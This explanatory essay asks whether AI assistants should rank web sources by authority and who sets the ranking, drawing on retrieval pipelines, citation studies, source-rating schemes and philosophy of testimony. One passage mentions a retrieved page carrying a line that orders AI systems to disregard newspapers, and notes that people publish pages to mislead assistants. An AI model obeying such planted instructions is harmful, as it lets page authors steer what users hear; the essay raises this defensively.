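# Should AI systems rank sources by authority, and who decides the ranking

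## What it means for an AI system to rank its sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer many questions by looking up web pages, which do not always agree. An assistant ranks its sources when it gives some more weight than others to resolve these disagreements. The ranking may be an explicit list that a company wrote, or a tendency that nobody chose and that only testing reveals.

Suppose a temporary stand collapses at a football match. By the next morning, the city government's website lists 14 people injured, a national newspaper reports 31, and a spectator who helped carry people out has posted that she counted at least 50. Someone then asks an assistant how many people were injured and wants the answer in one sentence.

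This is a source conflict, in which two or more retrieved documents give incompatible answers to the same question. Some conflicts can be resolved. The city may have counted only people taken to hospital by ambulance, and the newspaper may have added people who went to a clinic on their own. In that case both figures are right, and the assistant should explain what each one covers. But if all three figures are meant to cover everyone hurt, at most one is right. The assistant can pick a number or give a range, but a range also requires choosing among the sources, since "between 14 and 31" excludes the spectator's figure.

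### Where a ranking can enter

The usual machinery behind such answers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which software gives a language model retrieved documents and the model answers from them. In outline:

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine checks the queries against its index, a store of pages it collected earlier, and returns candidates.
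3. Software scores the candidates, keeps the best few and copies passages from them into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes the answer a word or so at a time. Each word depends on everything in that input and on what the model absorbed in training.
5. The system attaches links to some of the pages.

A ranking can enter at five steps, and the first is training, before anyone asks a question. The designer (whoever sets a system's training, retrieval and instructions, usually the AI company) chooses a huge body of text to train the model on, and can leave out some sites or repeat others so that they count for more. No training text covers a stand that fell yesterday, but training still shapes how the model treats the words "city government" and "spectator" in its input. For older events, training can supply the figure itself. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward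 Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that ChatGPT did not use search for most of its answers to free users who had not logged in. Those answers skip steps 2 and 3, so any preference among sources comes from training or from the designer's instructions.

The search index sorts sources more crudely, into those the system can find and those it cannot. If the newspaper blocks the crawler (the program that collects pages for the index), its figure of 31 never reaches the model, whether or not anyone has judged the newspaper unreliable.

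Next comes the order of the results. A model takes in only so much text per question, so the software has to choose which passages to pass on. A common way to score relevance is to convert the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, built so that texts on the same subject get similar lists, and then to measure how close the lists are. A high score shows that a passage is about the collapse. It carries no information on whether the passage is right. A designer who wants authority to count can add a term for it:

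score = relevance + *w* × authority

The weight *w* sets how much a source's authority adds to its relevance score. In a made-up example, the spectator's post, the newspaper story and the city's page have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82 and authority scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. The model receives only the two passages with the highest totals. With *w* at 0, it receives the post and the newspaper story but not the city's figure. With *w* at 0.2, the totals become 0.92, 0.99 and 1.02, and the spectator's post is left out instead. However well the model reasons, it cannot consider a passage that the software has already discarded.

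The model then weighs the remaining sources as it writes. The name attached to a claim can change the answer even if nobody programmed the model to respond to it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that they generally ranked governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. A designer can also influence the weighting deliberately, with a standing instruction such as "prefer official figures".

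The citations, the links that appear with the answer, come last. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, studied 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and reported that ChatGPT cited about 50% of the pages it retrieved and did not show users the rest.

Of the five places, citations are normally the only one where a user can see any of the ranking, and they show the outcome without the reasons. Someone who finds links to the city and the newspaper under the answer cannot tell whether the spectator's post was judged weaker evidence, was dropped at the scoring stage or was never in the index. Professionals who monitor these systems can see little more. *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026) reported figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks what AI systems cite. The discussion site Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from July 18 to August 7,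 2026, but only 0.52% by the middle of August. Promptwatch's co-founder thought the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but could not rule out a fault in the firm's data collection. If that explanation is right, a large community of eyewitnesses and hobbyists lost most of its place in the answers within about a week, and outsiders had to infer the change from the links.

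### Authority, reliability, popularity and relevance

Arguments about ranking often confuse four properties of a source. Authority is the standing a source has from its office, expertise or reputation, whether or not it is right in a given case. Here the city government has authority because it runs the emergency services and compiles the official count. Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind turn out to be true. A city may publish excellent figures on rainfall but poor ones on injuries at a stand that its own inspectors approved. Popularity is how many people read, share or link to a source, and by the next morning the spectator's post may well be the most popular of the three. Relevance is how closely a page fits the question, and the three pages barely differ in this.

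The person asking needs reliability, which is the hardest of these to measure. Software can count links, compare texts and check whether a web address belongs to a government. To measure reliability, someone has to collect a source's past claims and establish independently which of them were true. Designers therefore use something easier to measure as a stand-in, and much of the dispute over ranking by authority is about how well authority indicates reliability.

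Published counts of what assistants cite do not show why a source was chosen, because a citation can reflect its authority, popularity or relevance. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) found that Wikipedia led in the United States that month, with 10.1% of the citations that went to the top sources. Wikipedia has no official authority, but it is very popular and has a relevant page on almost everything. *ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (2026), a study by the marketing firm BrightEdge, found that the five sites ChatGPT cited most on health in August were all government or hospital sites. The US National Institutes of Health came first, appearing for 43% of the health prompts in the sample, while YouTube came first in Google's AI summaries. The study does not establish whether the Institutes lead because of their standing or because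 they publish a page on nearly every disease, but it does show that two companies' systems ordered sources differently when answering the same kind of question in the same month.

### Ranking sources and ranking instructions

AI companies also publish rankings of sources of instructions, as distinct from sources of facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the "chain of command" in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI kept a chain of command when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

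In the chain of command, "authority" means a right to direct the model, while in a ranking of sources it means a standing that makes a statement more credible. A user who types "the answer is 50" has some right to direct the conversation, but that is no reason to think that 50 people were hurt. The city's web page may be the best evidence available on the injuries and still have no right to give the assistant instructions. If the page contained a line ordering AI systems to disregard newspapers, a well-built assistant would treat the line as part of the page's content and not obey it.

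The two rankings overlap when an instruction tells the model which sources to use. For example, a developer running a news app can instruct the model to use only official figures, and the chain of command determines whether the model follows that instruction. Control over instructions is therefore one way to control what users hear as fact, although it does not affect whether the official figures are true.

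### From a page of results to a single answer

Search engines have ranked sources for decades. A results page for the stand collapse puts one link on top, and many readers never get past the first few. But the other sources stay on the page under their own names, and a reader who sees 14 injured in one headline and 31 in the next knows that the sources disagree. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. When an assistant replies "The collapse injured 14 people", it leaves out the other two figures, and the reader can't tell from the answer that the number is disputed.

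An assistant can report the disagreement, and a reader can follow the links. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report*, describes a survey across 27 countries and territories in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search. The gap is mostly due to fewer people using chatbots for news. The percentages cover everyone in the survey, and only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so somewhat under half of those users say they click through regularly. They were also more likely than search users to say that they click to verify the news. These answers are self-reported, and people probably overstate how often they check sources.

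Chatbots are a minor but growing source of news. In the same survey, the share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, when it was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source. In the United States, 15% of adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% said they never do (Haner, 2026).

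Figures for news alone understate how many people see a single answer, because search engines now write answers too. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search during the previous week. Weekly use of AI tools for getting information of any kind has also risen, from 11% of respondents in 2024 to 38%. A person who would never ask a chatbot for the news may still see a one-sentence account of the stand collapse at the top of an ordinary search.

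How much people trust chatbots' answers is less clear. Simon found that 75% of people who use AI for factual questions trust the answers, as do 72% of those who use it for news. The Reuters Institute found much lower trust in chatbot news, at 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else, but the two surveys covered different countries and may have worded the question differently. In Haner's data, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Simon's respondents mostly said they use AI because it is fast and easy, and only 21% said they use it because its information is more reliable than what they find elsewhere.

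Some people ask for the ranking directly. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in the news is low. In such places the usual authorities are in doubt, so a chatbot's assessment of them may carry more weight.

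### Whether to rank, and who decides

The stand collapse raises two independent questions. One is whether an assistant should rank its sources in advance. Under a fixed ranking, the assistant applies the same order of sources, or kinds of source, to every claim, so it keeps the city's figure of 14 until a source ranked at least as high corrects it. Under evidence weighting, the assistant judges each claim by the support offered for it, including the source's record. It would ask how the city, the newspaper and the spectator each arrived at their number. A designer can also combine the two by starting with an order that evidence can overturn.

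The other question is who should set the ranking, or the rules for weighing evidence. The AI company can do it, since it builds the system and answers for its mistakes. An outside rater, meaning an organisation or community separate from the company, can publish reliability ratings for the company to adopt. A government can set by law which sources come first. Or readers can choose which sources their assistant should trust.

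## The case for a fixed ranking by authority

The main argument for a fixed ranking is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will make fewer mistakes by adopting its answers outright than by mixing them with your own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this argument about political authority in the 1980s, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Philosophers call it the track record argument, and they call the position it supports pre-emption. Under pre-emption, Zagzebski writes in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply joining them.

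When an authority settles a question, other reasons still exist but no longer count. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light who knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but stops only because the law requires it. An assistant with a fixed ranking treats lower-ranked sources the same way. If a spectator counted at least 50 injured and the city reports 14, the assistant would answer "14" because the city ranks higher.

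### Why deferring beats mixing

Raz asks what happens to someone who defers only partly. This person makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. When this changes her mind, she is wrong only as often as the authority. In the other cases she keeps her own answer and is wrong more often, so her overall record is worse than the authority's.

Some made-up numbers show how far below. Take yes/no questions, such as whether the stand collapse injured more than 20 people. The authority gets 90% of them right and the judge 70%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken too. Over 1,000 questions, the results are:

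| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 630 | 270 |
| Authority wrong | 70 | 30 |

The two disagree on 340 questions, or 34%, and the authority is right on 270 of those, or 79%. A judge who always adopts the authority's answer gets 900 questions right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gains 35 correct answers and loses 135, which leaves her with 800.

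People make this mistake even in simple settings. Lackey reports that Zagzebski's book cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to predict green 75% of the time and red the rest, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

To beat the authority, the judge has to tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right. Suppose she overrides it only when she feels certain. She is wrong in 270 disagreements and right in 70, so to break even she must be about 3.9 times as likely to feel certain when she is right as when she is wrong. If she feels certain in 40 of the 70 and 30 of the 270, she gets 910 answers correct and beats the authority. If she instead feels certain in 80 of the 270, she gets 860 correct, fewer than the authority.

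Knowing where the authority is weak also helps. A city government that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about injuries in a stand that its own inspectors approved. A judge who is right 70% of the time on that subject should trust her own judgment over the city's. But a language model trained on official documents may share the officials' mistakes, and if it is wrong whenever they are, overriding them never helps.

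Even a judge who never overrides the authority has some useful information, because the authority is right 95% of the time when the two agree and 79% when they disagree. Strict pre-emption discards that information. A designer could instead keep the city's figure as the answer and have the assistant add a warning when other evidence conflicts with it.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends pre-emption on different grounds. An expert has usually already weighed the layperson's evidence, and with more skill, so a layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice. He defends pre-emption only when the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

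The stand collapse may fail the first condition. The spectator helped carry people out, and if nobody from the city has spoken to her, her count is evidence the city lacks. The case for a fixed ranking is weaker on the morning after an accident than when the top source has had time to gather the lower sources' evidence, as a statistics office or a review of medical trials normally has.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts pre-emption but distinguishes authority over action from authority over belief. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left creates a good reason to do so, even if there was none before, whereas an expert's statement can only pass on good reasons the expert already had. If the city guessed at 14, ranking it first does not make 14 any better supported.

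### Persuasive arguments for false conclusions

The track record argument assumes that the judge is less reliable than the authority. People who reason well might doubt that this applies to them. The blogger Scott Alexander answers that doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he reposted in 2019. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those rebuttals convinced him too.

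Reading more arguments did not help Alexander judge Velikovsky's theories, but sampling other fringe writers did. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. One theory traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, for instance, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what archaeology professors say. If a false argument would sound as convincing to him as a true one, his being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion.

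An assistant that reads the open web faces the same problem, and some people publish pages there to mislead it. Language models have also made it very easy to produce a fluent case for almost anything, while a long record of accurate reporting still takes a long time to build. This favours judging a claim by who published it rather than by how well the page argues for it.

The essay supports ranking sources by authority only in some cases, though. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and sets it aside mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong, and an assistant that always sided with the professors would not help them do that.

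### Practical advantages

A fixed ranking also makes a system easier to manage. The designer can predict what the assistant will say when the city and the newspaper disagree, and two people who ask the same question on the same pages should get the same figure. When an answer is wrong, the designer can trace it to an entry in the ranking and change that entry. Making a page's text more persuasive also does not raise its rank.

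Outsiders can audit the ranking only if they can see it. NewsGuard, a company that sells assessments of news sites, owns a large set of ratings but allowed Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) to print only five scores as examples in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. A company that uses a secret list can still predict how it will rank sources, but readers have to trust the list without seeing it.

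### How Wikipedia, NewsGuard and Google rate sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a list of "perennial sources", the ones whose reliability they repeatedly debate. They discuss each source on a public noticeboard, considering factors such as its reputation for accuracy, editorial control, corrections and use by other reliable sources. A source normally joins the list after two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment. Its entry summarises the consensus, which ranges from "generally reliable" through a middle category to "generally unreliable" or "deprecated", a status that rules out nearly all use. Editors deprecated the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* in 2017. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, and a new discussion can change the result. Many excellent journals are not on the list because editors have not needed to debate their reliability.

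NewsGuard employs journalists, who mark each site as passing or failing nine criteria. A pass earns all the points for that criterion and a fail earns none. In the version that the company has used for years, the points are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
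| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its content creators and gives information about them | 5 |

The analysts ask a site for comment before they fail it on a criterion, and they explain each score in a report called a "Nutrition Label". In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources and promises regular updates. Academics often use the scores. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for example, classifies every site that scores below 60 as unreliable.

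A quarter of the points are for openness about owners, advertising and staff. Openness may go along with accuracy, but the two are different, and an accurate site run by an anonymous expert would lose points. A site that failed only the first and most heavily weighted criterion would still score 78.

In June 2026 NewsGuard announced NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the news using only about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources the company has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign power, or scores below 60. The first rule can exclude a source that scores well above 60, such as the site with 78 points. The chatbot also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that the company's journalists have debunked, so it can cite the debunking when a user asks about one.

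NewsGuard AI uses its list to admit or exclude sites, but the list doesn't determine what the chatbot should say when two admitted sites disagree. The company handles those cases with some of its 41 "editorial safeguards", which require the chatbot to cite a source for every fact and to report all sides of a story.

The case for NewsGuard AI, NewsGuard's chatbot, is that the leading chatbots draw on unreliable sites. In NewsGuard's own audits, the leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. But the audits used claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, and NewsGuard AI can look those up in the company's catalogue. A fair comparison would need false claims that are not in the catalogue yet. The launch announcement includes no error rate for NewsGuard AI on any test.

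Google pays thousands of search quality raters, through contractors, to judge samples of search results using long, public guidelines. A rater identifies a page's purpose, checks whether it could harm or deceive, looks up what independent sources say about the site and its authors, and grades the page from "Lowest" to "Highest". Trust is the central quality in the guidelines, with experience, expertise and authoritativeness contributing to it. Standards are higher for pages that could affect a reader's health, money or safety. First-hand experience counts, so a rater could give the spectator credit for having been there.

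Google uses these grades to test whether a change to its search software improves results overall, not to change any page's position directly. The handbook therefore influences the order of millions of sites that no rater has looked at, but it does not show where a particular newspaper ranks. Of the three systems, it is the furthest from a fixed ranking of named sources.

### How far the raters agree

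A fixed ranking depends less on the choice of rater when raters agree. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found a fair amount of agreement, with correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They merged the sets into a list of 11,520 sites, with Reuters at the top and the health-conspiracy site Natural News at the bottom. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* also combine ratings from several raters, on the reasoning that this dilutes the bias of any one of them.

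The agreement is narrower than the number 11,520 suggests. No rater had covered more than 8,178 of the sites, and software estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. NewsGuard had 1,691 sites in common with the website Media Bias/Fact Check but only 44 with a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. Some of the agreement also comes from counting the same opinion more than once, because some sets of ratings were built from others. One set, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated low, and another combines lists from several other organisations.

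The raters mostly agree about the extremes but can differ widely in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03. NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92, and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58. A cut-off makes such differences matter more, because a threshold of 0.60 excludes a site rated 0.58 from the answers entirely.

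Lin and colleagues suggest that the agreement among raters may reflect real differences in journalistic standards, but they concede that merging the ratings would not remove a bias shared by all the raters. Their study compares ratings with other ratings, so it does not test whether highly rated sites are more accurate. That would require checking the sites' claims.

### When an authority says something absurd

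Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves a person no way to reject an absurd statement. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, her authority on morals, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has overwhelming evidence against this, but the pastor's word has replaced all of it, so on Zagzebski's view it would be rational for her to agree. An assistant that deferred to the city's website in this way would likewise have no way to reject a typing error that put the number of injured at 14,000 in a ground that holds 3,000.

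Grundmann replies that an authority displaces only reasons from its own field. A patient whose doctor prescribes more pills than anyone could swallow can refuse without medical training. She can also find out whether other doctors disagree. Similarly, an assistant could reject the figure of 14,000 after looking up the ground's capacity.

Grundmann adds that a statement can sound absurd and still be true. Most people expect that adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave almost no gap between rope and ground, but if the rope were lifted evenly, the gap would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. A student who rejected every surprising statement from her physics teacher would learn very little physics.

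This answers the objection for gross errors, but an assistant that checks the city's figure against the size of the ground is weighing evidence as well as following the ranking. The check also can't catch errors that sound reasonable. If 50 people were hurt and the city reports 14, knowing the ground's capacity won't help the assistant find the mistake.

Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. She suggests deferring to them except when one is certain that they are wrong. This improves on full deference only if that certainty is reliable enough. With the numbers used earlier, it has to be 3.9 times as common when one is right as when one is wrong.

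Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), concerns experts who exploit the people who defer to them. Hexsel argues that a narrower version of pre-emption does not leave people at such an expert's mercy. The people behind a source could similarly exploit those who rely on it if they know it will always come first, so a ranking needs some way to demote it. Choosing the authority in the first place is also difficult. Lackey points out that someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely conclude, after careful reflection, that their teachings are her best guide, because her community shaped the beliefs with which she reflects. Whoever draws up a ranking also starts from beliefs shaped by their background, so it matters a great deal who draws it up.

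### Standing and prejudice

A ranking by authority can also carry prejudice. Listeners cannot investigate everyone who tells them something, so they use stereotypes to judge who is credible. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, accepts that this can be entirely proper. But if a stereotype contains a prejudice against the speaker, the listener believes her less than he should. He may miss something true, and he wrongs her by treating her as less able to know things than she is.

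In Fricker's example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her boyfriend Dickie. Dickie's father dismisses this as "female intuition", as opposed to facts, but she is right. Prejudice can also lead listeners to believe a speaker more than they should, for example when his accent suggests an expensive education.

Some groups have had much less access than others to the offices and titles that confer authority. A ranking that puts governments first and private individuals last, as the models in *Whose Facts Win?* generally did, will discount many people for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy. It will do so on every question, for everyone who uses the assistant.

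A defender of a fixed ranking can answer that it should follow each source's measured record and ignore its social standing. She can add that judging case by case does not protect against prejudice. Dickie's father judged Marge's claim on the spot, without consulting a list, and thought he was being objective. A written ranking at least lets a critic count how many local or minority publications it places near the bottom and ask why.

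I find no flaw in that for publications with a measurable record, and NewsGuard accepts local start-ups and single-author newsletters. But it does not help the spectator, who has no record of reporting on injuries at football matches and probably never will.

### One score for a whole outlet

The third objection is that a single score conceals differences within an outlet. A newspaper's court reporting may be excellent and its nutrition coverage careless, and its opinion columns may include claims that its news editors would cut. Lin and colleagues admit that sites rarely, and perhaps never, publish work of uniform quality. They also note that low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press reports, so a system that uses the ranking may reject an accurate report because it appeared on a low-rated site.

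NewsGuard gives sites points for handling news and opinion responsibly, but it adds those points to a single total, so a site that blurs the two scores 12.5 points lower for everything it publishes. Wikipedia's editors go further by splitting some outlets into several entries. They treat *Forbes* staff articles as generally reliable and articles by its outside contributors as generally unreliable, and they rate Fox News's talk shows and its coverage of politics and science separately from the rest of its news.

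A ranking can be split only so far, because each part needs its own evidence. Suppose an outlet is right 90% of the time and someone checks 200 of its claims. The measured rate will usually fall between 86% and 94%. If the checker divides those claims equally among ten topics, each topic has 20, and its measured rate can easily fall anywhere from 77% to 100% by chance. Many differences in the finer ranking would then be noise.

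Lin and colleagues accept the loss of precision because having professionals check each item separately would take too much time and money. This reason is weaker if software can do the checking well.

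## The case for weighing the evidence claim by claim

Experts normally base their opinions on evidence, so an assistant that can examine that evidence needs their opinions less. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains why by tracing how an expert comes to believe something.

If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it. Experts find that evidence, and it convinces them. To someone who knows only that an expert believes the claim, the belief suggests that good evidence exists, and good evidence suggests that the claim is true. The expert's belief adds nothing for someone who already has the evidence, because the belief was useful only as a sign that the evidence existed.

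Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night. Night matters only because it makes the sprinkler more likely to be on. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night, and Yudkowsky holds that an argument screens off authority in the same way.

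In his main example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally surprising statements about rocks. A listener who hears nothing more should believe the geologist far more readily. If both then give full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has a minor advantage at best. But if one speaker has a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does not close the gap between them.

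The city reported on its website that 14 people were injured in the stand collapse. If it also published a list of the injured, with the time and place of each person's treatment, an assistant could count the names. A copy of that list on the newspaper's website would support the figure nearly as well as the city's own copy. But the assistant would still need some reason to think the list was genuine and complete, and part of that reason would be who compiled it.

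### What standing still adds

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do without authority entirely. A leading expert is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and a listener can't make up for that by studying the evidence in favour. Some steps in an argument also depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. And a listener who doesn't understand the argument hears only "impressive noises".

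These limits matter a great deal for an assistant that reads web pages, because most pages give a conclusion with only a sentence or two of support. The city's page gives a number but no list of names, so the assistant is mostly back to inferring from the city's standing that somebody probably counted properly.

The essay is therefore a poor basis for the strong form of evidence weighting, in which an assistant ignores standing altogether. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* comes closer to that position. It cites research suggesting that experts who make judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance, and are prone to much the same biases. If that held for every kind of question, an assistant could disregard titles and offices. But the research is about uncertain judgements, which are quite different from an astronomer's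 date for the next eclipse or a hospital clerk's count of the names in an admissions book.

In the moderate form, the assistant bases its starting estimate on each source's standing and revises it in light of the evidence. It first gives the city's figure more credence than the spectator's, then adjusts its credence in both as it learns how each of them counted. This is the form worth comparing with a fixed ranking, and it needs a rule for how far each piece of evidence should move the estimate.

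### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory supplies the rule. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update on the evidence, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that an inspector checked the temporary stand on the morning of the match, and the assistant starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A news agency then reports that the inspection took place. If agencies with this record are nine times as likely to report an inspection when it happened as when it didn't, the report multiplies the odds by 9. The odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

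Then the assistant finds the inspectors' logbook, which has no entry for that morning. Suppose inspectors forget to log one visit in 20. A missing entry is certain if nobody came and has a 5% chance if somebody did, so it is 20 times more likely if the claim is false. Dividing the previous odds of 9 to 1 by 20 gives 0.45 to 1, so the probability that the claim is true falls to 31%.

Instead of the agency's own page, the assistant may retrieve pages from three outlets that each copied the agency's report. There is still only one report, so the probability is still 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. But an assistant that treats the three pages as independent will multiply 9 by 9 by 9 and get odds of 729 to 1.

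| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The agency's report | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three copies, counted correctly as one report | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three copies, wrongly counted as independent | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One report and the empty logbook | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| Three copies wrongly counted, and the empty logbook | 36 to 1 | 97% |

The last two rows show the effect of the mistake. The logbook should overturn the report, but an assistant that counts the logbook wrongly hardly changes its view and remains almost sure of something that is probably false.

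Weighing the evidence claim by claim gives a different answer from deferring to an authority only when there is specific evidence stronger than the authority's general record. The authority in the track record example, which is right 90% of the time, has a ratio of 9 if it errs equally often in both directions. The judge, who is right 70% of the time, has a ratio of only about 2.3. The logbook can therefore outweigh the authority's opinion, but the judge's own opinion can't.

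The answer depends on decent estimates of the ratios, however, and an assistant that misjudges the inspectors' habits will get it wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. If inspectors forget to record one visit in five, the missing entry has a ratio of only 5 and the inspection is still 64% likely.

### Copied reports and independent reports

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out in general terms when a second opinion adds anything to the first. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, since they hold the same views, and yet a thousand of them add nothing. For two sources, the calculation is:

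combined ratio = ratio of the first source × how many times more probable it is that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true than if it is false

A blind follower agrees in either case, so the second factor is 1. Goldman points out that the follower need not agree every time for this to hold. If a website reprints only 40% of an agency's reports but chooses them without regard to whether they are true, the factor is still 1.

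A source that repeats someone else's report can still add evidence if it would have caught some of the errors. For example, a newspaper might call the inspectors' office before running the agency's story. If it prints 80% of such stories that are true and 40% of those that are false, its decision to print doubles the odds on the inspection from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. A second agency that was as reliable as the first and had questioned its own witnesses would raise the odds to 81:1.

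An assistant should count the independent origins of a claim, not the pages that repeat it. Identical phrasing, a shared agency credit or links to the same press release all suggest that pages have a common origin. False stories also spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

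Goldman argues against assuming that sources, even experts, are independent when there is no sign of copying, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third party. He concludes that the smaller group in a dispute can be more credible than the larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

### Judging experts without being one

The same paper addresses a problem that an assistant shares with a juror, which is how to choose between two experts who disagree without knowing the subject well enough to say who is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that someone in that position might still have, and software can check part of each.

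| Goldman's evidence | What software can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Arithmetic, quotations, whether a cited page supports the claim | Premises that only a specialist can judge |
| Agreement from other experts | How many agree, and whether they share wording or citations | Influence that leaves no trace in the text |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Degrees, licences and posts | Whether the appraisers deserve trust |
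| Interests and biases | Declared funding and ownership | Undisclosed interests, or a bias that a whole field shares |
| Track records | Past statements against later events | Claims that no later event settles |

Arguments can help even a listener who can't assess them directly. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent raises and he rebuts none of hers, she probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, since a well-coached witness can do that without knowing much.

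To show how interests can affect findings, Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their most promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. To the extent that sponsorship itself explains it, a company-sponsored study will seldom be unfavourable whether or not the drug is good, so a favourable conclusion is only weak evidence for the drug, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

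Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, although it seems that only an expert could know whether another expert's past answers were right. His solution is that some claims become easy to check with time. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some skill, and a layperson can recognise that skill without sharing it. This also counts against ignoring standing altogether, because in some fields experts have earned their standing by giving answers that laypeople could later check.

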